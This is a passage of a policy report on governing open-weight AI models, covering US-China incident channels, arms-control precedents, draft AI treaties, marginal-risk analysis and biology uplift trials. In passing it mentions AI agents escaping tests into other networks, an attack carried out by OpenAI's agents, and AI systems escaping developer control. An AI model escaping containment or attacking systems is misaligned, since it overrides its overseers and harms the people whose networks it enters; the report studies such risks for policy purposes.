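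Xi's state visit to the United States followed within days. On 26 September both governments announced a communication channel for incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round due in November. The American text calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it AI. Stan (2026) points out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House published no definition of an incident. Stan also quotes Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, who warned that such dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

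EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that by mid-November neither government had publicly settled who would staff the channel, what would trigger an alert or what the recipient should do next. Bessent said either government could quickly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. For a closed model, the meaning of "its" is fairly clear. If an OpenAI agent escaped from a test and entered a Chinese company's network, OpenAI could tell Washington, and Washington could tell Beijing that it was an accident.

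With an open model, "its" could mean the country that trained the model, the country where it was running, or the country of the person using it. If a gang in a third country attacked an American power company with Kimi K3 on a server in Virginia, Beijing would have nothing to report, because neither Moonshot AI nor the Chinese government could see the attack. Washington would have the evidence and would have to decide whether to tell Beijing about a Chinese model that no Chinese person had misused. If it said nothing and an American official publicly blamed "Chinese AI" for the attack, Beijing might reasonably take this as an accusation.

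Shared definitions matter as much as phone lines for reporting incidents. An unofficial group of Chinese and American experts spent part of its 13th meeting, held in Dubai in November 2025, discussing what each country means by "loss of control", according to Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (2025). The two countries would need to have the same discussion about a category for misuse of openly published models.

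According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that the US and China would use a dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create the alert channel. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November. The only result on AI that Bessent described afterwards was an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Three days before the meeting, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips.

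By early December, neither government appeared to have announced that a separate November round had taken place or that the channel was open. They may have talked privately. The next chance for an announcement is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when the two presidents are due to meet again.

A reporting channel would also work only if the other side answered. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined the US defense secretary's request to speak to his Chinese counterpart. AI incidents would put similar pressure on both sides, since a government may invite sanctions or ridicule by admitting that a model from one of its companies caused an accident.

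### Reporting harm without knowing the maker

Governments have long needed warning of dangers that other states would rather hide. The Soviet Union did not publicly acknowledge the April 1986 explosion at the Chernobyl nuclear plant until two days later, after workers at a Swedish power station had detected the fallout. Within five months governments had adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. If an accident at a facility under a state's control could spread significant radiation across borders, the convention requires that state to notify the countries that might be affected.

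The convention suits closed models better than open ones, because a reactor has a known location and operator. Radiation also helps to reveal an accident that a government conceals, whereas a stolen password carries no comparable trace of the model that stole it. In 2017 monitoring stations across Europe detected radioactive ruthenium, and French scientists traced it to an area near the southern Urals, but Russia denied that any of its plants had released it.

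Disease reporting depends much less on finding whoever is responsible. Under the International Health Regulations, which took effect in 2007 and bind 196 states, a government must notify the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours of judging that an event may be an international emergency. Officials answer four questions:

- Is the effect on public health serious?
- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
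- Is there a significant risk of international spread?
- Is there a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade?

A government must notify the WHO if it answers yes to at least two of the questions, even if it does not know the cause. The WHO may also ask a government to confirm reports from journalists, doctors or other countries, and the government should begin to do so within 24 hours.

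Compliance has been uneven. In April 2009 Mexico confirmed an unusual outbreak, later identified as a new strain of influenza, a day after the WHO's regional office asked. The first victim of the West African Ebola epidemic died in Guinea in December 2013, but the government did not notify the WHO until March 2014, mainly because local doctors had not recognised the disease. On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a notice about pneumonia cases on the website of Wuhan's health authority. The WHO requested information the next day and received details on 3 January, a day later than the rules allow.

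Honest reporting can also hurt the country that does it. South Africa told the WHO about the Omicron variant of the coronavirus on 24 November 2021, and within days Britain, the EU and the United States had restricted travel from southern Africa. The WHO's regulations contain no penalty for failing to report. Their main strength is that outsiders can raise the alarm, and the WHO has estimated that more than 60% of first reports of outbreaks come from unofficial sources.

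The American and Chinese governments could similarly define an AI incident by its effects. They could ask whether the harm was serious, whether the method was new, whether it was likely to spread to other countries, and whether the other government might mistake it for an attack. The Belgian case would qualify if the agent had exploited a previously unknown flaw in widely used software. Officials could answer all four questions before anyone knew which model the gang had used.

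National cyber-response teams already collect most of the information they would need to report such incidents. They help victims, analyse malicious software and warn others about the flaws that attackers use. Many exchange technical details through the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), a worldwide association founded in 1990. Chinese rules that took effect in November 2025 require operators of critical infrastructure to report larger cyber incidents within an hour. Beijing and European governments can both demand reports from victims, whatever tool the attacker used.

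Victims may hide an attack to protect their reputation, or never notice it, and many have no duty to report. Their reports also seldom show whether AI was involved. Governments could improve the reports at little cost by adding questions to the existing forms, asking whether the attack ran at a speed that suggests automation, whether any recovered file contains instructions to a model, and whether the victim can preserve its records for comparison with those of hosting companies. If Belgian police investigating an attack on a hospital could then ask American hosts to search their logs for the hospital's addresses, they might identify an open model within days, provided the hosts had kept the text of the requests.

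No such search would find a model on the gang's own machines. Belgium could still warn other hospitals about the flaw within a day of the attack. If investigators ever learned which model the gang used, it would be from an arrest months later. That information could then help correct the statistics and perhaps inform a decision about the developer's next release.

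## What do arms-control regimes show about surviving the spread of a technology?

Governments have limited several kinds of weapons even after the knowledge of how to make them had spread. The limits worked best where someone with the knowledge still needed a material or a facility that inspectors could find. Someone who has downloaded a model's weights needs only chips, which anyone can rent. These precedents therefore offer much more support for limiting the training of new frontier models than for trying to contain a model after its release.

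### Why states refuse inspection

Arms control is rare, even when it would save both states money. The world spent $2.7 trillion on its armed forces in 2016, about 2.2% of its output. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) finds this incomplete, because a state could end the fear by letting inspectors in. Most states refuse because inspectors looking for forbidden weapons also see other things, such as how well a base is defended. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. If any inspection that could catch cheating would also expose the inspected state to attack, no agreement can satisfy both sides.

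Their argument rests on a mathematical model in which one state may secretly build a weapon while another watches. In each period, building costs k and succeeds with probability λ. If it fails, the watching state notices the attempt with probability τ. G is what a finished weapon would be worth to the cheat, compared with being punished, and S is the most the watching state can offer as a reward for compliance. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep the agreement if

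[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

The left side is the reward multiplied by the chance of losing it, and the right side is the expected gain from cheating. If λ is 0.1, G is 50, k is 1 and S is 10, the expected gain is 4, so the watching state has to notice at least a third of failed attempts. If satellites and spies would reveal only a fifth, the agreement needs inspectors, and the first state will admit them only if their findings would not weaken it too much.

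Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's arming in the past two centuries. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how few supplies it had. Limits on large warships succeeded for over a decade because spies could count the ships. Iraq obstructed inspectors in the 1990s. In Coe and Vaynman's account, it had no forbidden weapons left to hide but feared that the United States would use what the inspectors learned to overthrow Saddam Hussein. They cite research that found no evidence for another explanation, that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran.

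The third case, the Cold War, includes a success. In the early 1980s the United States proposed to inspect any Soviet missile site at any time, but later realised that it could not accept the same terms itself. The two governments then designed a narrower inspection, in which a sensor at the gate of one factory would show whether a missile leaving it was of a banned type, without revealing the details of other missiles. The treaty that followed in 1987 eliminated both countries' intermediate-range land-based missiles.

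### What the trade-off means for weights

Inspecting a data centre is riskier than inspecting a missile factory in one respect, because a finished model fits on a hard drive that an inspector could carry out. A company that keeps its weights private would have good reason to resist any inspection that brought outsiders near the weights, and so would its government.

This objection mostly doesn't apply if the developer plans to publish the model, because the weights will soon be public. The developer may still want to protect its training data and methods. An agreement not to publish certain models would need hardly any inspection, because anyone can see a release. But a government might claim that thieves had leaked the model, and other governments could struggle to disprove it.

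The difficulty is in the other part of the formula. Coe and Vaynman assume that a state needs many periods to finish a weapon, which gives its rival time to react. Publishing a model takes an afternoon, so a developer that decides to publish will almost certainly succeed at once. λ then becomes 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever τ is, and the condition shrinks to S ≥ G − k, so better monitoring makes no difference. The agreement holds only if the publishing country values the agreement's future benefits more than the release.

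That condition may be easier to meet than it looks. Unlike a secret weapon, a published model gives its owner little military advantage, because rivals get the same file. The publishing country does gain influence, free improvements from other developers and perhaps sales, but a modest reward for not publishing, such as easier access to chips, might be enough to sustain an agreement. The agreement could not survive a country changing its mind, however, because the other side's threat to withdraw the reward would be useless once the weights were public.

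### Telling military uses from civilian ones

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) adds two features of the technology itself. One is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones. If that is difficult, inspectors have to look closely to detect cheating. The other is how widely armies and businesses use the technology. If its use is widespread, close inspection will reveal secrets that have nothing to do with the agreement.

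| | Narrow range of uses | Used throughout the economy or armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Military and civilian uses easy to tell apart | Best prospects: long-range missiles since 1970 | Modest prospects: warships, aircraft, artillery |
| Hard to tell apart | Modest prospects: nuclear and chemical technology | Worst prospects: cyber weapons, drones, modern biotechnology, satellites since 1970 |

A technology can move between these categories, as long-range rockets did. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a freeze in missile numbers. Both launched satellites and tested missiles with the same rockets from similar pads, so the Americans wanted inspectors on site, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s military missiles stood in underground silos, while space rockets had grown larger and flew from well-known launch centres. The Americans could then tell them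 apart by satellite, so they dropped their demand, and the two sides agreed on limits.

Satellites, by contrast, became useful for navigation, surveillance and commerce after 1970, and a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Three rounds of talks on banning anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. Vaynman and Volpe call this category, at the bottom right of the table, the "dead zone". Of the five technologies in it, only biotechnology has an arms-control agreement, and that agreement has no inspections. The pattern is striking, but Vaynman and Volpe classified all 24 technologies in their data themselves, and rivalry or bad timing also explains some of the failures.

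They put AI in the dead zone, and open-weight models fit the description. The same model can repair a program or attack it. Outsiders can test what a published model can do, which they usually cannot do with a secret weapon, but the tests do not show what each user intends to do with the model. Hospitals, banks and armies already run such models on their own computers, and no government would let foreign inspectors look through all those computers.

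AI chips look more promising. Vaynman and Volpe did not test their theory on chips, because their study left out components and manufacturing equipment, but its reasoning would put chips nearer to warships. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) note that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips by their large, fast memory and specialised circuits. Businesses use them widely, so inspections would have to be limited, but states could find most large clusters through their own intelligence and sales records.

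For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest rules on what states do rather than on what they possess. Other states can observe an attack without inspecting anyone's computers, but they can respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for an attack on one power station, but it is harder to accept for a published model, which people may misuse for years.

### Four weapons after the knowledge had spread

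The theory explains why states reach agreements, but an agreement can still fail once more people know how to make the weapon. This section examines four regimes to see what governments could still control at that point.

| Regime | What governments still controlled | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force 1970 | Enriched uranium, plutonium and the plants that make them | 191 parties; four more nuclear-armed states |
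| Chemical Weapons Convention, in force 1997 | Listed chemicals and the plants that make them | Over 72,000 tonnes of declared weapons destroyed; attacks in Syria |
| Biological Weapons Convention, in force 1975 | No international inspection; national rules on dangerous pathogens | A vast secret Soviet programme; few known attacks by other groups |
| Missile Technology Control Regime, founded 1987 | Exports of missiles, engines, guidance systems and materials | 35 members; about 30 states with ballistic missiles |

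The basic knowledge of how to make a nuclear bomb has been available for decades. Between 1964 and 1967, an American weapons laboratory asked a few physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design one from public information. They produced a credible design but could not have built it without highly enriched uranium or plutonium. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assumes that a first bomb takes about 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium, and making either material requires a large industrial effort.

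The treaty's inspectors therefore track nuclear material. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA monitors over 700 declared facilities with more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals. Vaynman and Volpe think states accepted this intrusion because nuclear plants are isolated from the rest of the economy and the armed forces. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections could reassure Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

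In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Today nine do. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea left it and tested a bomb in 2006. The treaty is only part of the reason the number stayed low, since American alliances and the cost of a bomb also discouraged many countries. Inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq, a treaty member, until after the Gulf War of 1991. But even states that had stolen designs for enrichment machines needed years to build and run them, and that delay gave other governments a chance to act.

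Chemical weapons are easier to make. Their recipes are old and many of the ingredients have ordinary uses, so the Chemical Weapons Convention grades chemicals by how useful they are in peacetime. A country may hold no more than one tonne of nerve agents and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, for research and similar purposes. Factories that make large amounts of common industrial chemicals must declare their output and may be inspected. One such chemical is phosgene, which was used as a poison gas in the First World War and is also used to make plastics. Chemical companies pressed for limits on these inspections to protect their trade secrets.

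Chlorine is not on any of the Chemical Weapons Convention's lists, because it is widely used to treat water and make plastics. The convention bans only its use as a weapon. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons. International investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on the town of Douma in 2018, killing 43 people. A general model that writes good code is more like chlorine than a nerve agent. It is too useful to ban, and a rule against misusing it works only on people who fear punishment.

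The convention's other weakness concerns people outside governments. In 1995, before the convention was in force, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released the nerve agent sarin on the Tokyo subway and killed more than a dozen people. The cult had bought the ingredients through front companies and built its own plant. The convention's controls on listed ingredients would make those purchases harder today, but someone who has already downloaded a model has no ingredients to buy.

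Of the four, biological weapons give the closest parallel to open weights. A microbe copies itself, so a small sample can become a large stock in an ordinary laboratory. The convention prohibits biological weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it in 1972 and then expanded its weapons programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Moscow did not admit the truth until 1992. Negotiators spent six years on an inspection system, but in 2001 the United States rejected their draft, arguing that inspections would not catch cheating and would expose American commercial and defence secrets, which is the trade-off Coe and Vaynman describe.

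Even so, few groups have managed a serious biological attack. Aum Shinrikyo tried to spread anthrax and botulinum toxin and failed, partly because growing and spreading a deadly organism takes practical skill that papers don't teach. No treaty or inspector controlled that skill, but its scarcity helped prevent attacks. A capable model could make it less scarce by coaching users through laboratory problems.

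Missile controls rest on an agreement among suppliers rather than a treaty. Members agree not to help others build large missiles, especially those able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. The controls had some success, as when Argentina gave up its Condor II missile, partly funded by Egypt and Iraq, under American pressure in the early 1990s. But North Korea never joined, and it sold missiles and technology to Iran and Pakistan, which based their own longer-range missiles on them. One supplier outside the group was enough to weaken the controls, just as one holdout can defeat a limit on publishing weights. The damage spread more slowly than it would with weights, because North Korea had to build and ship each missile it sold.

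### What the proposed AI treaties would do

Several AI proposals borrow from these regimes. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical agreements. The draft by Scher and colleagues is much more detailed. It would limit training to 10²⁴ FLOP and further training of existing models to 10²³ FLOP, and would require American and Chinese inspectors in the data centre to approve any run above 10²² FLOP.

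The United States and China would form a council in which each had a veto. Within 120 days of the treaty's start, every member would have to move its clusters of more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent in other chips, into declared facilities. Members could not sell AI chips to outsiders without special permission, and research that made training cheaper would be illegal. If a country tried to build a superintelligence, meaning an AI able to destroy humanity, members could start with sanctions and then disrupt the project by other means.

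Sixteen H100s running at half speed, in a low-precision format that doubles their usual rate, take about a week to perform 10²² operations. A group with unregistered chips could therefore train small models, but it would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ operations, the level at which the draft bans training. The draft's cap on further training is weaker, because the same chips could perform 10²³ operations in about ten weeks and substantially improve an existing model without any inspector seeing it.

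Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models trained above their limit by mid-2025, many of them with open weights. They judged it infeasible to stop people from using models already published. They hope only to prevent large modifications, so people could still make the smaller ones that remove safeguards.

The draft restricts where people could run the largest models, because it limits an undeclared cluster's memory to 1,280 gigabytes as well as limiting its speed. At half a byte per weight, Kimi K3 takes 1,400 gigabytes, so the chips running it would have to be in a declared facility. Any model below about 2.5 trillion weights would still fit on undeclared chips.

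Scher and colleagues acknowledge that precedents show only that such rules are possible, not that they would work for AI. They hold an AI agreement to a much higher standard than the nuclear treaty. They compare a single superintelligence built outside the agreement to a mass nuclear exchange, so the agreement would fail completely if a state like North Korea built one. They think existing models are not dangerous enough to enable this, but that if governments waited until one was, they would have to control the running of models as well as training.

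In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI-safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, doubt that treaties of this kind would work. They argue that armed forces want the abilities a moratorium would prohibit, and that each side would carry on for fear of the other's secret work. They expect deterrence to work better. A state that saw a rival close to a decisive lead in AI could sabotage the project, first by cyberattack and if necessary by bombing the data centres, and they think this threat would discourage anyone from seeking such a lead.

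Their plan also includes keeping dangerous AI from terrorists and hostile states, mainly by tracking AI chips as governments track enriched uranium and by protecting private weights from theft. They think a model's spread can't be reversed once its weights are public, so they propose that nobody publish a model with the skills of an expert virologist.

This line is narrower than Scher and colleagues' treaty and easier to reconcile with open models. It resembles the Chemical Weapons Convention's strictest list, which covers substances with few peaceful uses, and Chinese legal scholars have proposed something similar. But a state could not enforce it by tracking chips, because a person who wants advice on growing a pathogen needs only a few thousand words from a model, and generating them takes very little computing. Chip controls can, however, limit someone who wants to run thousands of AI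 hackers at once.

Both plans also leave open how states would respond to a breach. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, argues that Washington is reluctant to confront violations because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The end of the 1987 missile treaty gives this some support, since the United States complained of Russian violations for years before it withdrew in 2019. The choice would be harder if the breach were a company publishing its model's weights, because the government would have to give up an entire agreement over one upload, and doing so would not bring the weights back. The government would be strongly tempted to overlook the breach, and other developers would notice if it did.

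### Does the nuclear analogy hold?

The comparison between chips and uranium carries much of the weight in these proposals. Three differences count against it.

Each new bomb needs its own uranium, so a government that seized half of a terrorist group's uranium would halve the number of bombs the group could make. Seizing half of the group's copies of a model would achieve nothing, because the group could replace them at almost no cost.

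AI also has far more civilian uses. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the success of nuclear inspections to the isolation of nuclear plants, and AI is not isolated in this way. An overly strict nuclear regime makes some countries pay more for electricity, while an overly strict AI regime interferes with hospitals, schools and software companies.

Finally, running a model consumes no material. The physics of a chain reaction fixes roughly how much uranium a bomb needs, so the IAEA can use the same figure year after year. But the compute needed for a given AI capability keeps falling. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that it falls threefold each year, so a capability that needed 10,000 chips would need about 40 after five years. For this reason, they would prohibit research into more efficient training. Nuclear arms control never required such broad restrictions on ordinary science.

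One reply is that the nuclear analogy applies to training, not to the finished model. Frontier training depends on a narrower supply chain than the nuclear one. According to Scher and colleagues, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing them, and two or three companies dominate the specialized memory these processors need. A government would find it much harder to copy this industry in secret than to hide an enrichment plant. China is developing its own chips, but they are still worse than the best foreign ones.

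The reply is convincing for models that nobody has trained yet, because governments can find and inspect AI chips, as they can enrichment plants. The comparison fails for trained models, because their weights, unlike enriched uranium, can be copied and emailed. A regime modelled on the nuclear treaty could therefore work only while every dangerous model's weights stayed private, and it would have to treat publishing them as seriously as the treaty treats handing over a bomb. It would also have to deal with companies that want to give their models to the world, a problem the nuclear treaty never faced.

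### Which aims the precedents support

Slowing development at the frontier has the strongest precedent. The United States and China have most of the chips and the leading developers, and the nuclear treaty shows that a few powerful states can hold back many others for decades if they control a scarce input. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the two countries might gain a couple of years. That could be enough for someone who wants time for safety research, but not for someone who thinks a single failure would be fatal.

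The Chemical Weapons Convention offers weaker but real support for withholding a few narrow capabilities before release. It works partly because chemists agree on what sarin is, and AI has no equivalent list of dangerous capabilities. Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for deciding when a developer should release an advanced model openly. Scher and colleagues think one step governments could take now is for Washington to work out standards with Beijing for open models that might help make biological or chemical weapons. Those standards would be a more useful start than a treaty, which no government is ready to sign.

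Rules on use also have a decent record. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned the use of chemical and biological weapons in war without limiting who could make them, and the main European armies did not use gas against each other on the battlefield in the Second World War. Early in Scher and colleagues' plan, the United States and China would promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks or hospitals. That promise would survive the spread of open-weight models because it does not depend on keeping the tool scarce. It would restrain governments that fear retaliation but have little effect on criminals.

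None of the four regimes offers much help in keeping published capabilities from criminals. Each relied on uranium, ingredients, engines or skill remaining scarce. A criminal with the weights of a strong cyber model has most of what a cyberattack requires and can rent the hardware.

Even aims with good precedents need two governments that want an agreement. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) distinguishes three reasons for negotiating: disarmament, stability and gaining an advantage over the other side. It shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. Washington and Beijing could likewise sign an AI agreement for different reasons, although Beijing would probably resist one that looked designed mainly to protect American companies.

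The timing of such a bargain is hard to predict. In a 2026 book, the political scientist Jane Vaynman finds that political upheaval inside a country, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. Existing agreements are also declining. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* lists three abandoned treaties that steadied relations between Russia and the West, and notes that Russia stopped sharing information under a fourth in 2023.

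A disaster might change minds faster. Baker and colleagues point to the cooperation that followed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. A partial ban on nuclear tests came within ten months, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not open for signature until 1968. In between, only one more country, China, tested a bomb, so the treaty could still restrain most of the world. An AI treaty that took six years to negotiate would face wider spread, because in 2026 open models were matching the cyber skills of the best closed ones within about four to seven months.

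## Could a regime rest on preparation instead of prevention?

An AI treaty that took six years to negotiate would come too late to keep today's AI capabilities scarce. Some researchers want governments to assume that criminals will get strong models a few months after the leading companies build them, and to use those months to repair software, screen DNA orders for dangerous sequences and plan for attacks. This approach could help a lot against cyberattacks and less against engineered diseases, but it does almost nothing about an AI system that escapes its developer's control.

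Much of the case for preparation comes from researchers who study open models. They argue that published weights bring large benefits and that people often assume the weights add more harm than the evidence shows.

### Marginal risk

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to measure the marginal risk of publishing a model's weights. A model that explains how a disease spreads adds nothing if a library book explains it equally well. For each kind of misuse, they would have an analyst take six steps:

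- say who the attackers are and what they would do
- describe the risk that exists without open models
- describe the defences that exist without open models
- gather evidence of what open models add
- judge how easily defenders could respond to the addition
- state the uncertainties and assumptions

They compared seven published studies of misuse with this list and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six studies might still be right about the danger, but they had not shown that open models increase it.

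Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases. They judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, because attackers had used free search tools for years, defenders could run the same tools with better access to their own systems, and no criminals were known to have used an open model this way. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent. Anyone can fine-tune an open image model to depict a particular person, and many such models run on a phone. The maker of a closed model can block these requests, but users of an open one can easily remove the block.

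The cyber verdict was reasonable in February 2024 but is now out of date. It rested on the assumption that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance between attackers and defenders would not change much as models improved. By August 2026, anyone could download a model that builds complete attacks. That month, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that researchers at the company Dream had found that an automated attack on Taiwan's government used open-source AI agents. This is evidence of misuse, but it does not prove that the attackers needed open weights, because an open-source agent program can call a closed model.

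Such proof will usually be hard to get, because an attacker who runs a model privately leaves no logs with anyone else. A government that waited for clear evidence of marginal risk would therefore tend to find it late. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method cannot weigh a release's benefits against its risks or account for dangers nobody has foreseen.

### The benefits of openness

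Scientists need a model's weights to study how it works inside, and they need the model to stay available so that others can repeat their experiments. Developers of closed models regularly retire old versions, and their safeguards can block legitimate research, such as simulations of online abuse.

Open weights also make it cheaper to enter the market. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million in rented chips in early 2024, and a company that started from Meta's weights avoided that cost. They expect a wider choice of models to make the economy less fragile, since a fault in one model spreads to every product built on it. They compare this risk to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that mattered because most computers relied on processors from a few designers. But users of open models still depend on chip makers and cloud companies,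 so open weights do little to reduce the concentration of power among them.

Organisations that hold the weights can keep their data on site, adapt the model and go on using it if the supplier raises its prices or cuts them off. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a search-and-rescue drone must respond without waiting for a distant data centre and keep working when it loses its connection.

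For a safety regime, the most important argument for open models is that they help defenders. Hugging Face needed one to investigate the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents because, according to Brookings, the safeguards on the closed models it tried first did not distinguish between analysing an attack and launching one. Aspen Digital, a technology policy programme, concludes that organisations should prepare for emergencies by having a capable model that no outside company can restrict. Closed developers could fix part of this problem by approving defenders in advance, but a small hospital may not know that it needs approval until someone attacks it.

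### The dispute of July 2026

These arguments became a public dispute when Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 and some American officials reportedly considered banning American companies from using Chinese open models. On 24 July, a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Willison counted 235 signatories in *Open letters about AI development* (2026), including Nvidia, Amazon and, later, OpenAI. Anthropic was the most prominent company that did not sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

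The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that altered copies are hard to trace or reverse. They oppose a ban because attackers will use advanced AI anyway, so defenders need models of similar strength. They also consider it dangerous to rely on a few closed models, which can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect. They want the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models.

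Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company statement on 27 July, denying that he had ever wanted a ban and calling open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He worries most about authoritarian governments overtaking the United States in AI, and publishing model weights makes no difference to that danger. He would address it by tightening chip controls and stopping large-scale distillation. To address misuse by criminals and terrorists, he wants mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. He thinks the tests would have to include Chinese models to work, and that Beijing might agree because biological weapons threaten China too.

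The disagreement is narrower than the publicity suggested, since both sides oppose a ban and want targeted legal measures against illegitimate distillation. They disagree about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and his main example is biology. A sufficiently capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes years even in the best case.

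Both sides have commercial interests. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models and several signatories rent out computers to run them, while Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them. But Amodei has the stronger argument on biology, because the signatories do not mention it. Their argument that defenders need the attackers' tools works for software, which defenders can repair with the same skills attackers use to break it, but not for disease, because a hospital that can use a model to understand viruses still has to wait for a vaccine.

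Amodei's proposal also has a gap, because he does not say what should happen to an open model that fails its test. If governments could block its release, they would be licensing publication, and otherwise the test would only be a warning.

### Evidence from biology

Amodei wants testing to settle these questions, and some tests exist for biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the best AI models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in a real laboratory on tasks that model how a scientist would make a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus.

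Only four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five without it (6.6%). AI users did better on four of the five individual tasks, especially growing cells, where 69% succeeded compared with 55%, but in the full sample each of these differences could have been due to chance. AI users also tended to get further through each procedure before they failed. Combining all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62.

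The trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result is therefore good evidence against a huge effect but weak evidence against a moderate one.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports a very different result for work done on a computer, where AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The most likely explanation for the contrast is that knowing the answer is only part of laboratory work. Participants in Hong and colleagues' trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what healthy cells look like and how to handle them.

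There are good reasons not to apply the laboratory result to the models of December 2026. Most participants used models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4, which are more than a year old. Models that anyone can download now outperform them on general benchmarks, although none of the published estimates of the lag between open and closed models covers biology. The 2025 models often gave participants wrong genetic sequences, and Hong and colleagues note that newer specialised systems do so less often. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed the models a photograph of their work. People have since had more practice with AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

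The trial also measured how much AI helps people who already have the internet, not how much more open models help than closed ones. The companies had switched off their filters for the participants, so the AI group had roughly the same help available as someone using an open model. Someone limited to a well-guarded closed model would presumably have gained less.

### The lag as an adaptation window

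If an ability will spread anyway, the time before it does is valuable. *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, by the policy researcher Helen Toner (2025), responds to Hendrycks and colleagues' plan to keep dangerous AI from terrorists indefinitely. Toner distinguishes following the frontier, which always takes the most compute, from restricting a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. The fixed ability takes less compute every year, so a government that wants to keep it scarce has to watch more and more people. She compares this to a world in which bombs need less uranium each year, until inspectors have to watch anyone who owns a large plot of land, because soil contains traces of uranium.

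Toner would treat the lag between closed and open models as an "adaptation buffer". Once the best closed model can do something dangerous, governments know roughly what criminals will soon be able to do, and can prepare. They can lengthen the buffer by delaying open releases or by forecasting abilities before any model has them. So Toner accepts some prevention, but as a way to gain time. She reports that many supporters of strict controls, when she presses them, also want a delay of only a year or two.

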